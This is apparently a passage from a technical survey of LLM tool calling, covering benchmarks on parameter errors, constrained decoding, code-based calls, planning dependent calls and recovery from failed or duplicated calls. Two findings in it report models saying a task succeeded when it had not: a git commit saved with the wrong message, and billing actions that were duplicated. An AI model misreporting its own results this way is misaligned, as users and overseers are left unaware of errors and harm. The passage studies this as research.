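Two detailed breakdowns of these errors mostly cover models from 2024, so their rates are probably too high for current ones. Chen, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared models' calls with reference calls in *ACEBench* and sorted the mistakes. Wrong parameter values, the errors a schema check is least able to catch, were the most common in every model they analysed, and badly formatted output came second. Wrong function names and wrong types were rarer.

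*HammerBench* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) measures how errors change during a conversation. It simulates a phone assistant whose users often leave out details, as real users do: 76% of the requests in the logs it draws on were shorter than ten tokens. In one part of the test, the assistant asks for one missing detail at a time. After each answer, the model must write the call with the details given so far and leave unknown parameters empty. The table gives error rates in percent at the first and last turns.

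| Model | Invented parameters, first → last | Missing parameters, first → last | Wrong values, first → last |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8.5 → 6.6 | 3.4 → 8.8 | 2.9 → 8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.6 → 7.0 | 2.4 → 8.0 | 1.5 → 4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12.8 → 11.0 | 1.3 → 6.0 | 1.8 → 4.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 36.8 → 15.2 | 1.6 → 22.1 | 1.2 → 4.2 |
| Ministral-8B | 52.5 → 18.1 | 2.9 → 7.0 | 1.0 → 5.4 |

At the first turn, the models had little information and filled in fields that they should have left empty. In one benchmark example, the assistant asked for a passenger's name and ID number, and the user gave only the name, Bob. The model entered 123456789 as the ID. By the last turn, the models made up fewer values but left out or garbled more of what the user had told them, because there was more to carry over.

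Models also lost details when the user changed their mind after a call had run. One user asked for a route from People's Square to an airport and then named a different destination, and the model's second call left out the starting point. With such changes, GPT-4o completed an average of 56.5% of a conversation's turns before its first error, down from 68.5%. Changes made before the call did not hurt its performance.

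HammerBench probably understates how often models fill in wrong values. Its prompt instructed the models to copy times as the user had worded them, such as "8 a.m. tomorrow", so they never had to convert them, as the airline's model must when it turns "Saturday" into a date.

### Constrained decoding

A harness can check a call after the model has written it. Alternatively, the software that runs the model can stop it from writing an invalid call in the first place, a method known as constrained decoding. Li, Zhang and Lv (2026), in *Constraint Tax in Open-Weight LLMs*, describe how common engines for open-weight models do this:

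1. The engine compiles the schema into a grammar in the form of a finite-state machine, which is a set of states with a list of the tokens that may follow each one.
2. The model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, as it always does.
3. The engine looks up the current state and sets the score of every forbidden token to minus infinity, which makes its probability zero.
4. The remaining probabilities are scaled up so that they add up to 1, and the engine picks a token from them.
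5. This token moves the machine to its next state, and steps 2 to 4 repeat until the call is complete.

Suppose the model has written `{"booking_id": "K7Q2MX"` and gives a comma a probability of 0.80, a space 0.10 and a closing brace 0.10. The schema also requires `flight_id`, so the call can't end yet and the engine masks the brace. The comma's probability rises to 0.80 / 0.90 = 0.89 and the space's to 0.11.

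Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, work out what this does to a whole answer. Let P(Y) be the probability that the model writes the answer Y without a constraint, and let Zₜ be the total probability of the allowed tokens at position t. If the grammar allows Y, its probability under the constraint is

P_C(Y) = P(Y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

Masking can't make a correct call less likely as long as the grammar allows that call, because no Zₜ exceeds 1. If the schema left BD412 out of its list of permitted flight IDs, the correct call would have a probability of zero.

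In a finished call, this method rules out malformed JSON, invented parameters, missing required parameters, wrong types and, if the schema specifies the date format, wrongly formatted dates. It does not prevent a call to BD420, because the grammar accepts any string between the quotation marks. A call that hits the length limit can still be incomplete.

In tests, valid format and correct content are largely separate. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested constrained decoding on the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL), which compares a model's calls with reference calls. The share of validly formatted calls from Qwen3-8B rose by 15.5 percentage points, but the share of correct calls rose by only 5.5. Llama and Mistral models already wrote valid calls every time, and constrained decoding did not change their accuracy.

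*Brief Is Better* (2026) reports a similar result for two small models that could choose only from existing function names. Without reasoning first, the 1.5-billion-parameter model chose the wrong function in 24.5% of cases and the 7-billion-parameter model in 9.5%. After 32 tokens of reasoning, both models still got more than a third of the calls wrong, and all of these errors were in the arguments.

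### Does the constraint make answers worse?

Developers have worried that a model reasons less well when it has to keep to a format. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it. On reasoning tasks in mathematics, science and logic, asking six open-weight models for formats such as JSON or XML lowered accuracy by 3.9 points on average. Enforcing the format lowered it by about another 1.6 points. Three recent closed models lost almost no accuracy when asked for a format, although one of them, GPT-5.4 nano, did far worse when a grammar enforced XML. Most of the loss disappeared when the models reasoned freely before formatting the answer.

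By contrast, Nguyen and colleagues found that constrained models matched or beat unconstrained ones when given the same prompt and output format. Rules that excluded impossible answers raised accuracy by up to 17.4%, but those gains came mainly from an artificial task, joining the last letters of several names, where the answer has a known length. Their proof also treats the reasoning as fixed. When a model reasons inside a JSON field, the mask can alter that reasoning, which may explain the difference between the two studies. It is therefore sensible to let the model reason before a tool call and to constrain only the call.

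Neither study tested tool calls, where a grammar can affect whether a model makes a call as well as how the call is written. In *Repair, Not Improvement*, Janghoon Lee (2026) gave three Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters requests in English and Korean, each with ten candidate tools. The grammar allowed only the ten tool names and "None". It improved the choice of tool over free generation in all six combinations of model and language. But when no tool fitted, correct answers of "None" fell in four of the six, by up to 29.5 points. The constraint pushed these models towards naming a tool even though they could still decline. The study doesn't cover larger models.

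Li and colleagues found a more severe side effect in a company's production system. Developers sometimes require the final answer to follow a schema so that another program can read it. When this requirement was switched on, several open-weight models stopped calling tools altogether. These models begin a tool call with a tag that opens with an angle bracket, and the answer schema forbade that character. The remedy was to run the model in two passes, first with tools and no schema, then with the schema for the answer.

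### Calls written as program code

A model can also write its calls as a short program in which each tool is a function. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) credits an earlier system called CodeAct with bringing this approach to agents, and Anthropic and the internet company Cloudflare have since proposed it for MCP tools. For the airline, the program could look like this:

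```python
booking = get_booking("K7Q2MX")
flights = search_flights("BOS", "DEN", "2026-12-12")
print([f for f in flights
       if f["departs"] < "12:00"
       and f["fare"] - booking["fare"] <= 80])
```

The harness runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment, and the model receives only the printed line with BD412. With JSON calls, the model would have to read the booking and all three flights and do the subtraction itself. This extra work is small for three flights but would be large for three thousand.

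*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two forms on 309 BFCL tasks with 14 models. Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the models. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for seven of the models, each with a margin of error of roughly 4 to 6 points.

| Model | JSON | Code |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 73.5 | 84.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 72.2 | 82.8 |
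| GPT-5.4 | 79.3 | 81.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 84.5 | 86.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 84.8 | 84.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| GPT-4o | 81.9 | 55.0 |

GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 failed because they wrote the two characters that stand for a line break instead of an actual line break, so any program longer than one line crashed. The GPT-5.6 models gained a lot partly because their JSON scores were low, below GPT-4o's. With code, they only matched the Claude models. The tools in this test only returned their own arguments, so the test measured whether models can write calls but not whether they can use the results.

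Rai (2026), in *Beyond Plain MCP*, had models complete whole tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools for functions such as chat, billing and calendars. In one comparison, a small model chose a few tools for each task, and the main model called them either as JSON or in code. Calling them in code instead of JSON raised the success rate from 82.4% to 98.3% for Qwen3.8-27B, from 86.6% to 93.3% for Gemma-4-26B and from 56.3% to 67.2% for Nemotron-3-Nano. It also cut token use by 62% to 72%. On a combined measure of success, tokens and time, only Qwen's improvement held up in the stricter statistical analysis, because the 119 tasks were variations on 21 templates.

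Code requires more documentation than JSON calls. The program above works only if the model knows in advance that `search_flights` returns a list and that the price is under `fare`. With JSON calls, the model can look at the result. In a setup where the models searched for tools themselves, Rai removed the descriptions of what each tool returns. Success with code fell from 89.1% to 66.4% for Gemma and from 55.5% to 16.0% for Nemotron, but by less than two points for Qwen. Gemma and Nemotron both did better with plain JSON calls.

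A program can also run `change_flight` right after the search, without pausing for the model to ask the customer to confirm. An airline that wants confirmation would have to enforce it in the function itself.

### Several calls at once

A model can put several calls into one output if none of them needs another's result. For a customer who could fly on Saturday or Sunday, it can search both days at once, which saves a round trip. It must wait for the results of `search_flights` before sending a `change_flight` call that depends on them.

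Patel and colleagues' results do not clearly show that writing parallel calls is harder than writing a single call. On tasks written for the benchmark, JSON accuracy averaged over the 14 models was 86.1% for single calls and 85.5% for parallel ones. On requests from real users, it was 76.6% for single calls and 66.1% for parallel ones, but these categories had only about 25 tasks each, so the gap may be chance. Code scored lower than JSON on parallel calls, with 71.4% on the benchmark's own tasks and 56.8% on user requests, largely because of the three models with the line-break problem.

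Writing calls as code can help when a task needs many of them, since a loop can produce any number of calls. On 32 tasks that required 7 to 48 calls, most models made every call with both JSON and code, but GPT-5 did so in only 71.9% of the tasks with JSON, compared with 96.9% with code. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote up to 70 JSON calls in one output without omissions, but got only 75% of the tasks with 72 calls right and none of those with 100. It could make 100 calls with code, and GPT-5.6 Sol could do so even with JSON.

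Code uses more tokens than JSON for small batches because its instructions take up room in the prompt. The two use the same number of tokens at about 26 calls, and at 48 calls JSON used 5,097 tokens while code used 3,535.

### Calls that change on the way

A correctly written call can still be altered before the target program runs it. When a model sends a shell command, the harness packs it into a message, a wrapper passes it to the shell, the shell interprets it, the operating system passes it on, and the target program parses it again. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens to calls along this path. A stage may strip quotation marks, so that `console.log("test")` arrives as `console.log(test)`. It may also replace text that looks like a variable, cut off a long command, or split one argument into two.

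To detect safely when a harness changes a call, one study replaced the receiving program with one that only records what it receives. It then compared the recording with the original using the receiver's own parser, because two different texts can mean the same thing. Across 261 work sessions on Windows, the study replayed 11,982 shell calls containing material at risk of being changed, such as code, backslashes or long text, and 10.0% changed. For Claude Code's Bash tool, the rate was 12.0%. When its wrapper merged pairs of backslashes, the wrong command ran without any reported error in 80.7% of cases. All ten harnesses in the study altered some calls, but on Linux, commands that the harness passed directly to Bash as an argument always arrived intact.

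The researchers tested their method by introducing seven known faults one at a time, each at one of the five stages. They sent 24 test texts through with each fault in place, for 168 injections in total. Only 30 of these changed what the program received. The method located the right stage in all 30 and raised no false alarms in the other 138. Their repair tool, Intact, which sends a command by a route that the faulty stage can't alter, restored 17 of the 30 calls and blocked the other 13.

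They then tested whether altered calls actually cause failures. Models attempted pairs of tasks that differed only in one piece of text, which was harmless in one version and prone to alteration in the other. A pair counted as lost if the model passed only the harmless version. Of the 360 lost pairs whose failure they could reproduce, 173 contained an altered call. They replayed the recorded actions exactly, repairing only the faulty stages, and 137 of the 173 now passed (79.2%). None of the 187 pairs without an altered call passed. Because the model's actions stayed the same, the repair must account for the 137 recoveries. Most of the other 36 pairs failed at an action that nothing had altered, or because the model had given up after a misleading error message.

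In another test, 13 models had to save a change to a code repository with a message that contained quotation marks. All of them wrote a correct command, but when Windows PowerShell was started in one particular way, only 1 of 39 runs saved the intended message. In 19 runs, the model reported success anyway.

The record of a conversation contains the call and its result but not what the program received, so failures are usually blamed on the model. Human reviewers traced 56 of 102 failures in the work sessions to the path between the model and the program. A language model that judged the same failures from the record attributed 97 of them to the model that wrote the call.

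These problems mainly affect shell commands. A call like `change_flight`, which passes two short codes in JSON, contains little that a parser could misread. Still, of the four servers in the study that take structured values, one altered some of those values and reported success.

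## Planning a chain of dependent calls

A call depends on another if it needs a value the other returns. In the flight example, the search needs the route and date from the booking, and `change_flight` needs a flight ID from the search. *Looped Language Models Improve Compositional Tool Calling* (2026) represents a task as a set of calls and the dependencies between them. These form a directed graph, with an arrow from each call to the calls that use its output. In the BFCL tasks that ask for several calls at once, no call depends on another, so they can run in any order. Another benchmark, NESTful, tests calls that use the output of earlier calls.

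Suppose the customer could also fly on Sunday. The graph then looks like this:

```
get_booking ─┬─> search_flights (Saturday) ─┬─> offer and consent ──> change_flight
             ├─> search_flights (Sunday) ───┤
             └── fare already paid ─────────┘
```

The two searches can run in parallel once the booking is known, while `change_flight` has to wait for both searches and the customer's answer. The longest path contains three calls, so the four calls take at least three steps. If the customer had given the route and exact dates at the start, the searches could have run alongside `get_booking`, saving a step.

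Some calls must run in a set order even though no value passes between them. If the model changes the flight and then rereads the booking to confirm the new departure time, the first call alters what the second one reads. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, declare which data each tool reads and writes, so that the software running the calls can keep such pairs in order.

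### Sending a chain in one step

Normally each call in a chain takes a separate step, because the model has to read one result before it can copy a value into the next call. Kovalenko and Redchych let the model write a reference instead, such as `$1.events[0].id`, which stands for a field in the result of call 1. The software works out the dependency graph from these references, runs all the calls that are ready, puts their results into the calls that refer to them, and moves on to the next level.

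They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, to use this notation and tested it on 498 simulated office tasks of the kinds it had trained on. It solved 99.4% of them with references and 100% with one call per step. References cut requests to the model by 25% and prompt tokens by 23%. An ideal solution needed only 2.11 calls on average, so these figures are weak evidence about long chains.

A reference can only copy a value, so it can't add a day to the booking's date or pick the flight that fits the budget. For steps like these, the airline's model would still have to pause between calls to work out the result, or write code that does the calculation. The software also blocks any irreversible call until the user has confirmed it.

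### Three ways to plan

A model that decides one step at a time, as in ReAct, can adjust to anything unexpected, but it may never plan the whole task. It can also get stuck repeating itself, as happened in the first ReAct tests.

This method becomes expensive on long tasks because each request contains the whole history. If the instructions and schemas take p tokens and every step adds m more, then N steps require the model to read

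N × p + m × N(N − 1)/2

tokens. With p = 3,000 and m = 500, 5 steps cost 20,000 tokens and 20 steps cost 155,000, so four times as many steps cost almost eight times as much.

The model can instead write the whole plan first. A simple program or a cheaper model then carries it out, and steps that don't depend on each other can run in parallel. This needs few requests to the main model, but the model has to guess what the tools will return when it writes the plan. If the airline has no Saturday morning flight within the budget, the rest of the plan is useless.

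Planning with revision combines the two. The model may check and correct the plan before anything runs, or write a new one after a step fails, which the next section covers. The model can also plan only the main stages and work through each one step by step, a hybrid that *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Language Model Agents* (2025) notes that the agent working on one stage can then receive a summary of the earlier stages instead of the full history.

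ReAct can cost much more than writing a plan in a single answer. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), GPT-4o used 1,400 tokens per task when it wrote its plan in a single answer and 40,200 with ReAct, and the price rose from about half a cent to 11 cents. Across four models, ReAct used between 15,500 and 40,200 tokens, and agents with a critic that reviews the work used between 39,100 and 52,300.

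Adding a plan to ReAct changes token use much less, because the model still works step by step. *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) measured 99,126 tokens per task for Claude Sonnet 4.6 with plain ReAct. Versions that also planned, with a second model predicting what the tools would do, used between 95,993 and 123,526. Judging from the totals, these averages cover only 8 to 23 tasks each, so the smaller differences mean little. SPIRAL, a more elaborate method, used 686,772 tokens per task, about seven times as many as ReAct.

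### Which way works better

*m&m's* (Ma, Huang et al., 2024) compared planning all tool calls at once with choosing them step by step, on 882 tasks that required up to three tools, such as identifying a garment in a photo and then looking it up in Wikipedia. All ten models chose tools better when they wrote the whole plan at once. GPT-3.5 gained the most, 21.8 points on a score that penalizes both missing and unnecessary tools, while stronger models such as GPT-4 gained less. Models working step by step tended to stop as soon as they read that a call had succeeded, even if the user's request was unfinished. However, the test favoured planning ahead because each task's sequence of tools was the same whatever the earlier ones returned.

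Ma and colleagues also had a program check the plans and report errors. With this feedback, many more of the weaker models' plans ran without errors, but it hardly helped GPT-4, whose plans already ran 98% of the time. Some models replaced correct tools with wrong ones while fixing an unrelated mistake.

*Prefix Executability* (Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also counts the errors made along the way. It compares four methods, using GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort and two older models. In the first, the model worked step by step. In the second, it wrote a plan that it could ignore. In the third, it was instructed to follow the plan. In the fourth, a language model first checked that each planned call used an existing tool, fitted the schema and had a source for every value, and the planner revised the plan if the check failed. The table shows GPT-5.4's results on 200 multi-turn BFCL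 tasks and 200 tasks from ToolSandbox, where calls change a simulated environment. "No invalid call" means that the environment could carry out every call in the trajectory.

| Method | BFCL: solved | BFCL: no invalid call | ToolSandbox: solved | ToolSandbox: no invalid call |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 61% | 69% | 59% | 74% |
| Plan written, free to ignore | 78% | 78% | 61% | 82% |
| Plan followed | 94% | 47% | 69% | 48% |
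| Plan checked, then followed | 94% | 94% | 63% | 94% |

On BFCL, following a plan raised the success rate by 33 points, but more than half of the trajectories then contained an invalid call that the model had to repair. For example, a model tries to delete a contact, has the call rejected, and then looks up the identifier it needed. Checking the plan in advance removed most of these errors without lowering the success rate. On ToolSandbox, the margins of error for the success rates overlap, so the ranking of the methods is uncertain.

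The advantage of checking did not carry over to customer service. Rezaeian and colleagues also ran all 164 airline and shop tasks from τ³-bench, in which a simulated customer replies during the task. GPT-5.4 solved the most tasks, 51%, when it followed an unchecked plan, but made the fewest invalid calls when it worked step by step. GPT-4.1 did best with a plan it could ignore. In a separate run, checking GPT-5.4's plans raised the share of trajectories without an invalid call by 0.6 points, which is within the margin of error, and added about 40,700 tokens and three minutes per task. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that the customer's replies make plans out of date, but they did not test this. That explanation would fit the flight example, where the customer's response to the prices may make an earlier plan unusable.

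### FuncBenchGen

With real tools it is hard to change the shape of a task while keeping everything else equal, and a model may know the tools from its training data. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, avoid both problems with FuncBenchGen, a program that invents new functions for every test:

1. It draws a hidden graph of the functions that the task requires, with an arrow wherever one function needs another's output.
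2. It adds distractors. A connected distractor accepts a value from the real chain but leads nowhere useful. A disconnected one has no link to the chain.
3. It gives each function a random name, such as `func_yep`, and describes its inputs and output only by invented types. The model has to work out the graph by matching the output type of one function to the input type of another.
4. It gives the model the list of functions, some starting values and the name of a target variable. The model can send several calls per step, up to twice the minimum number of calls overall, and then has to state the target's value.

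All values are three-digit numbers. A function returns the correct value only if all its inputs are correct. Otherwise it returns a random number with no error message, so a mistake early in the chain can make every later value wrong.

Maekawa and colleagues varied the number of required functions, the depth of the graph, the number of distractors (0, 10, 20 or 40) and the share of distractors that were connected (all, half or none). They generated five graphs for each combination. The table shows the success rates of seven models, averaged over all depths and distractor settings.

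| Model | 5 required functions | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 72.5% | 38.2% | 15.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 46.5% | 14.4% | 6.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31.5% | 13.8% | 7.2% |
| GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 7.6% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0% | 2.2% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 8.2% | 3.8% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 11.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Depth matters even when the number of required functions stays the same. With ten functions and a depth of 1, nine can run immediately and the tenth combines their results. GPT-5 solved nearly 90% of these tasks. At depths from 4 to 8 it solved fewer than 30%, so most of the difficulty came from the dependencies. An unbranched chain was slightly easier for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro than a graph of medium depth, perhaps because it leaves fewer choices at each step. With 40 required functions, GPT-5 solved no tasks at depths of 9 or more.

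Connected distractors lowered scores the most for nearly all the models. This agrees with the evidence from tool selection that distractors are hardest when they closely resemble the right tool. Disconnected distractors lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's score but not GPT-5's, which was higher with them than with no distractors. The tests without distractors included only 45 trials with ten functions, so GPT-5's gain may be due to chance.

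The models rarely called a function that didn't exist or gave the wrong number of arguments. Depending on the model, 67% to 81% of faulty calls used a variable whose value the model had not yet found, which is like calling `change_flight` before any search has returned a flight ID. In almost all the other faulty calls, the value was already established but the model passed a wrong one. In one trial, GPT-5 obtained the right number in its fifth call but used a number from a distractor instead in its ninth. Gemini 2.5 Flash mostly gave up, averaging about one call in the tasks it failed.

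Maekawa and colleagues then tried a simple remedy in which each function returned its own result together with a list of all the values found so far. The list contained no new information and repeated wrong values from earlier mistakes. On the 80 tasks with five required functions and connected distractors, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Most of the other models also improved, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or did slightly worse. A developer can add such a list to any set of tools. For example, the airline's harness could restate the booking code, the original date, the fare of $214 and the flight IDs found so far after each call.

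These scores are probably too low for current models. *When Strong LLMs Fail at Tool Use*, Megagon Labs' summary of the work after its acceptance at a 2026 conference, still gives the figures for GPT-5. The tasks are also harder than real ones in one respect, because a name like `func_yep` doesn't indicate when to use the tool, as `search_flights` would. The effects of depth and of restating values are better evidence than the scores, because each comes from comparing the same model under different conditions.

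### What hidden reasoning adds

Many models now write out reasoning, usually hidden from the user, before making a call. In a chain of calls, they can use this reasoning to work backwards from the goal. For example, `change_flight` needs a flight ID, which `search_flights` returns, and `search_flights` needs a date from the booking. The model can also list the values it already has and reject an unsuitable call before sending it. A model that decides step by step can therefore plan ahead without a separate planning stage.

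FuncBenchGen shows how much reasoning before a call can matter. Maekawa and colleagues ran GPT-5 on the tasks with five required functions at its default and lowest reasoning settings. At the default setting, it solved an average of 72.5% across all these tasks. At the lowest, it solved more than half of the tasks without distractors but fewer than 20% in every condition with them. Reasoning alone isn't enough, however, since GPT-5 mini also reasons before it calls and solved only 16.0%.

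A written plan can help even when a model already uses hidden reasoning. In the comparison by Rezaeian and colleagues, a written plan raised GPT-5.4's success on BFCL from 61% to 94%, although the model was already reasoning at high effort. The planning stage also gave the model extra computation, so the gain may not come from the plan alone.

### Tasks that cross several domains

A trip may involve a flight, a hotel and a rental car, each with its own tools and rules, and a change to one can affect the others. *T1-BENCH* (Winata, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) tests how models handle these dependencies, using simulated customers who search for, book, change and cancel such services. The benchmark has 525 tasks and 76 tools. Eleven of its domains cover one service, such as flights or restaurants, and 14 combine two to eleven services.

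Each of 12 models attempted every task three times. The table shows the share of tasks that five of the models solved at least once (pass@3) and all three times (pass^3).

| Model | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 61.3% | 41.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 55.0% | 29.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 50.7% | 34.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.0% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 20.4% | 7.2% |

Success fell as tasks combined more services, most sharply from four services onwards. With eight or eleven services, no model solved any task in any attempt. These two settings have only five tasks each, but the tasks are demanding, with 55 and 74 tools and conversations of up to 50 turns. Average token use rose above 1.7 million per task.

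The number of services only partly explains how hard a task is. Restaurant tasks involve a single service, yet on average the models solved only 3.5% of them at least once in three attempts, a smaller share than in several of the combined domains. The restaurant service has 15 tools, with separate ones for reservations, pickup orders and deliveries, so a model has many similar tools that it could confuse.

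The scoring is also very strict, because a task counts as solved only if the model reproduces the output of every call in a reference solution. A model that searches more broadly and then books the right hotel would fail. A language model judged the conversations and gave Claude Opus 4.6 an average of 4.98 out of 5 for helpfulness, but its scores agreed only moderately with human ratings. GPT-5.4 ran at low reasoning effort, which may partly explain why it scored below much smaller models. The test is therefore more useful for showing that combining services makes tasks harder than for ranking the models.

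### How errors compound

If a task needs N steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and the steps are independent, the whole task succeeds with probability pᴺ. Small error rates then add up quickly:

| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

To finish 90% of 20-step tasks, a model would have to get 99.5% of its steps right.

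Real tasks depart from this formula because a model can repair some of its errors. If it notices and fixes a share r of them, the effective success rate per step is p + (1 − p) × r. A model that gets 95% of steps right and repairs 80% of its errors reaches 99% per step, which raises its success over 20 steps from 36% to 82%. In an extreme example from Rezaeian and colleagues, Llama 4 Maverick followed unchecked plans on BFCL and solved 148 of the tasks, although only 10 of its 200 trajectories contained no invalid call.

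Successes are also correlated, because some tasks are easier than others. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of its tasks and 90% of the steps right in the other half. It averages 95% per step but completes 56% of 20-step tasks, well above the 36% in the table. T1-Bench shows how large these differences between tasks can be. Gemma 4 31B solved 61.3% of tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 41.1% all three times. If it had the same chance on every task and each attempt were independent, that pass@3 would imply a success rate of about 27% per attempt, and it would solve only 2% of tasks all three times.

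A longer chain can also make each step harder, since the model has more values to keep track of and more calls to choose between. GPT-5 solved 72.5% of FuncBenchGen tasks with five required functions, which corresponds to a 94% success rate per function. At that rate it would have solved 53% of the tasks with ten functions and 28% of those with twenty, but it solved 38.2% and 15.0%. The model had little chance to correct its mistakes, because FuncBenchGen returns a number for a wrong call that looks just like the result of a right one.

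## Recovering when a call fails

When a call fails, the harness normally puts an error message into the conversation as the tool's result, and the model decides what to do next. Repeating the call is appropriate for some errors but useless or harmful for others. *Same Error, Different Recovery* (Woo, Conde and Reviriego, 2026) classifies errors as transient, fixable, unrecoverable or ambiguous. A silent failure produces no error message, because the call reports success but returns wrong data or does the wrong thing.

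| Failure | Example from the airline | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Transient | `search_flights` returns "503 Service Unavailable" | Repeat the same call |
| Fixable | `search_flights` rejects "12/12/2026" and asks for the form YYYY-MM-DD | Correct the date and call again |
| Unrecoverable | `change_flight` returns "403 Forbidden: only phone agents can change group bookings" | Stop and tell the customer |
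| Ambiguous | `get_booking` returns "Booking not found" | Investigate, for example by asking the customer to check the code |
| Silent | `search_flights` returns Friday's flights instead of Saturday's, including the customer's own BD418 | Notice the mistake and search again |

An unrecoverable error ends the call but not always the task. If flight BD412 has sold out, for example, the model can still offer another.

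The right response to an error can also depend on the tool. A timeout from `search_flights` can be treated as transient and retried, because searching twice does no harm, but a timeout from `change_flight` is ambiguous because the change may already have gone through.

### Repeating a call that writes data

Suppose `change_flight` times out. The request may never have reached the airline, in which case the model should send it again. Or the airline may have moved the customer and charged the $54, but its reply got lost. The model receives the same timeout either way. If the airline's payment system treats every request as a new charge, repeating the call in the second case costs the customer another $54.

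*Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) measured how often models make this mistake. Li built a sandbox that simulates six services, including billing, email and software deployment, injects faults, and records every action that takes effect. Nine models worked on tasks such as billing several customers for an invoice. Each instruction ended by asking that every action happen exactly once. The table shows how often an action happened more than once. It leaves out GPT-4.1, which completed only part of the tests.

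| What happened to the request | Six frontier models | Two weaker models |
|---|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply got lost | 0.5% | 18% |
| It took effect, but the server reported an error | 8% | 47% |
| It was still on its way at the timeout and took effect 90 seconds later | 56% | about 70% |
| The network delivered it twice, with no error | 74% | 75% |

The frontier models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, handled lost replies well because they checked what had happened before retrying. In the flight example, such a model would call `get_booking`, see the customer on BD412 and not resend the change. This check fails when the first request is still on its way. The booking still shows the old flight, so the model sends the change again, and both requests take effect.

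Li proves that checking alone can't solve this problem. Until a delayed request takes effect, the model can't distinguish it from a lost one. A model that always completes the task after a lost request must eventually resend it. If the original request was only delayed and takes effect after the model resends it, the action happens twice.

Waiting before the check helps if the longest possible delay is short and known. When the delay was fixed at 90 seconds, a harness that waited two minutes before checking avoided duplicates in 99% of episodes. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour avoided them in only 84%.

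### Idempotency

An operation is idempotent if doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once. Setting a passenger's meal to vegetarian is idempotent, but charging a card is not. A tool can make such an operation safe to repeat by accepting an idempotency key, a code that identifies one intended action:

1. The model or the harness creates a key for the change, such as `K7Q2MX-BD412-1`, and sends it along with the call.
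2. The airline's server looks up the key. If the key is new, the server makes the change, charges the card, and stores the key with the result.
3. If another request arrives with the same key, the server returns the stored result and charges nothing.

Keys also protect against delayed requests and double delivery, because only one copy can take effect. In Li's sandbox, only two of the eleven kinds of write that were unsafe to repeat accepted a key at first. After Li made all eleven accept keys, four models attached one in 98% of episodes without further prompting, and the share of episodes with a duplicate fell from 28% to 4%. The models retried a delayed request with its original key 432 times, and none of these retries caused a duplicate. The remaining duplicates occurred when the model sent its first attempt without a key or changed the key for the retry, for example by adding "-retry1"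 to it.

A harness can also cause duplicates by itself, because networking software often retries requests automatically before any error reaches the model. When Li added such retries, the share of episodes in which every action happened exactly once fell from 72% to 50%. The models reported the task as completed in 90% of the episodes with a duplicate, so the user is unlikely to hear of the mistake.

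The models duplicated 28% to 31% of the actions that they could look up afterwards, but only 13% of those that they could not. Frontier models trusted out-of-date results when they could check, but otherwise they usually asked a human operator, who in this simulation always knew the truth. When Li removed the instruction to do everything exactly once, duplicates rose from 12% to 22% on the faults that a check could resolve, mainly because of the weaker models.

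### Failures without an error message

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) compares failures that produce an error message with failures that don't. Its test, Loud/Quiet, uses 24 multi-turn BFCL tasks in simulated environments such as a file system, a trading platform and a travel service. Each trial had at most one fault, which was a timeout, a missing tool, a renamed parameter, or a successful call that returned altered data, such as a number that was 20% to 60% off or a list with an item missing. Kraishan tested six models, a reasoning and a standard version each of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3.

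The models treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of the trials with an error message but in only 58.8% of those with altered data. They also reported a problem in 26.8% of the trials in which the call had worked, so some of the 58.8% may be reports they would have made even if the data had been correct. The type of error message made almost no difference. The models apparently responded to error messages and paid less attention to whether the data made sense. However, the test counts a problem as missed if the model noticed it but wrote nothing about it.

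Across three pairs of models, the reasoning versions detected failures 9.3 percentage points less often than the standard versions, although they changed their next action more often. Both versions reached the right final state about equally often. The gap in detection was clearest for Qwen3, and three pairs are too few for a general conclusion.

With altered data, the models reached the same final state of the environment as in a fault-free run in 60.4% of trials, close to the 63.3% agreement between two fault-free runs. Only a missing tool clearly lowered the figure, to 39.9%. But a wrong value that the model reads and never writes to a database can still mislead the user. The airline's customer, for example, could turn down BD412 because of a wrong fare, and the booking system would show nothing unusual.

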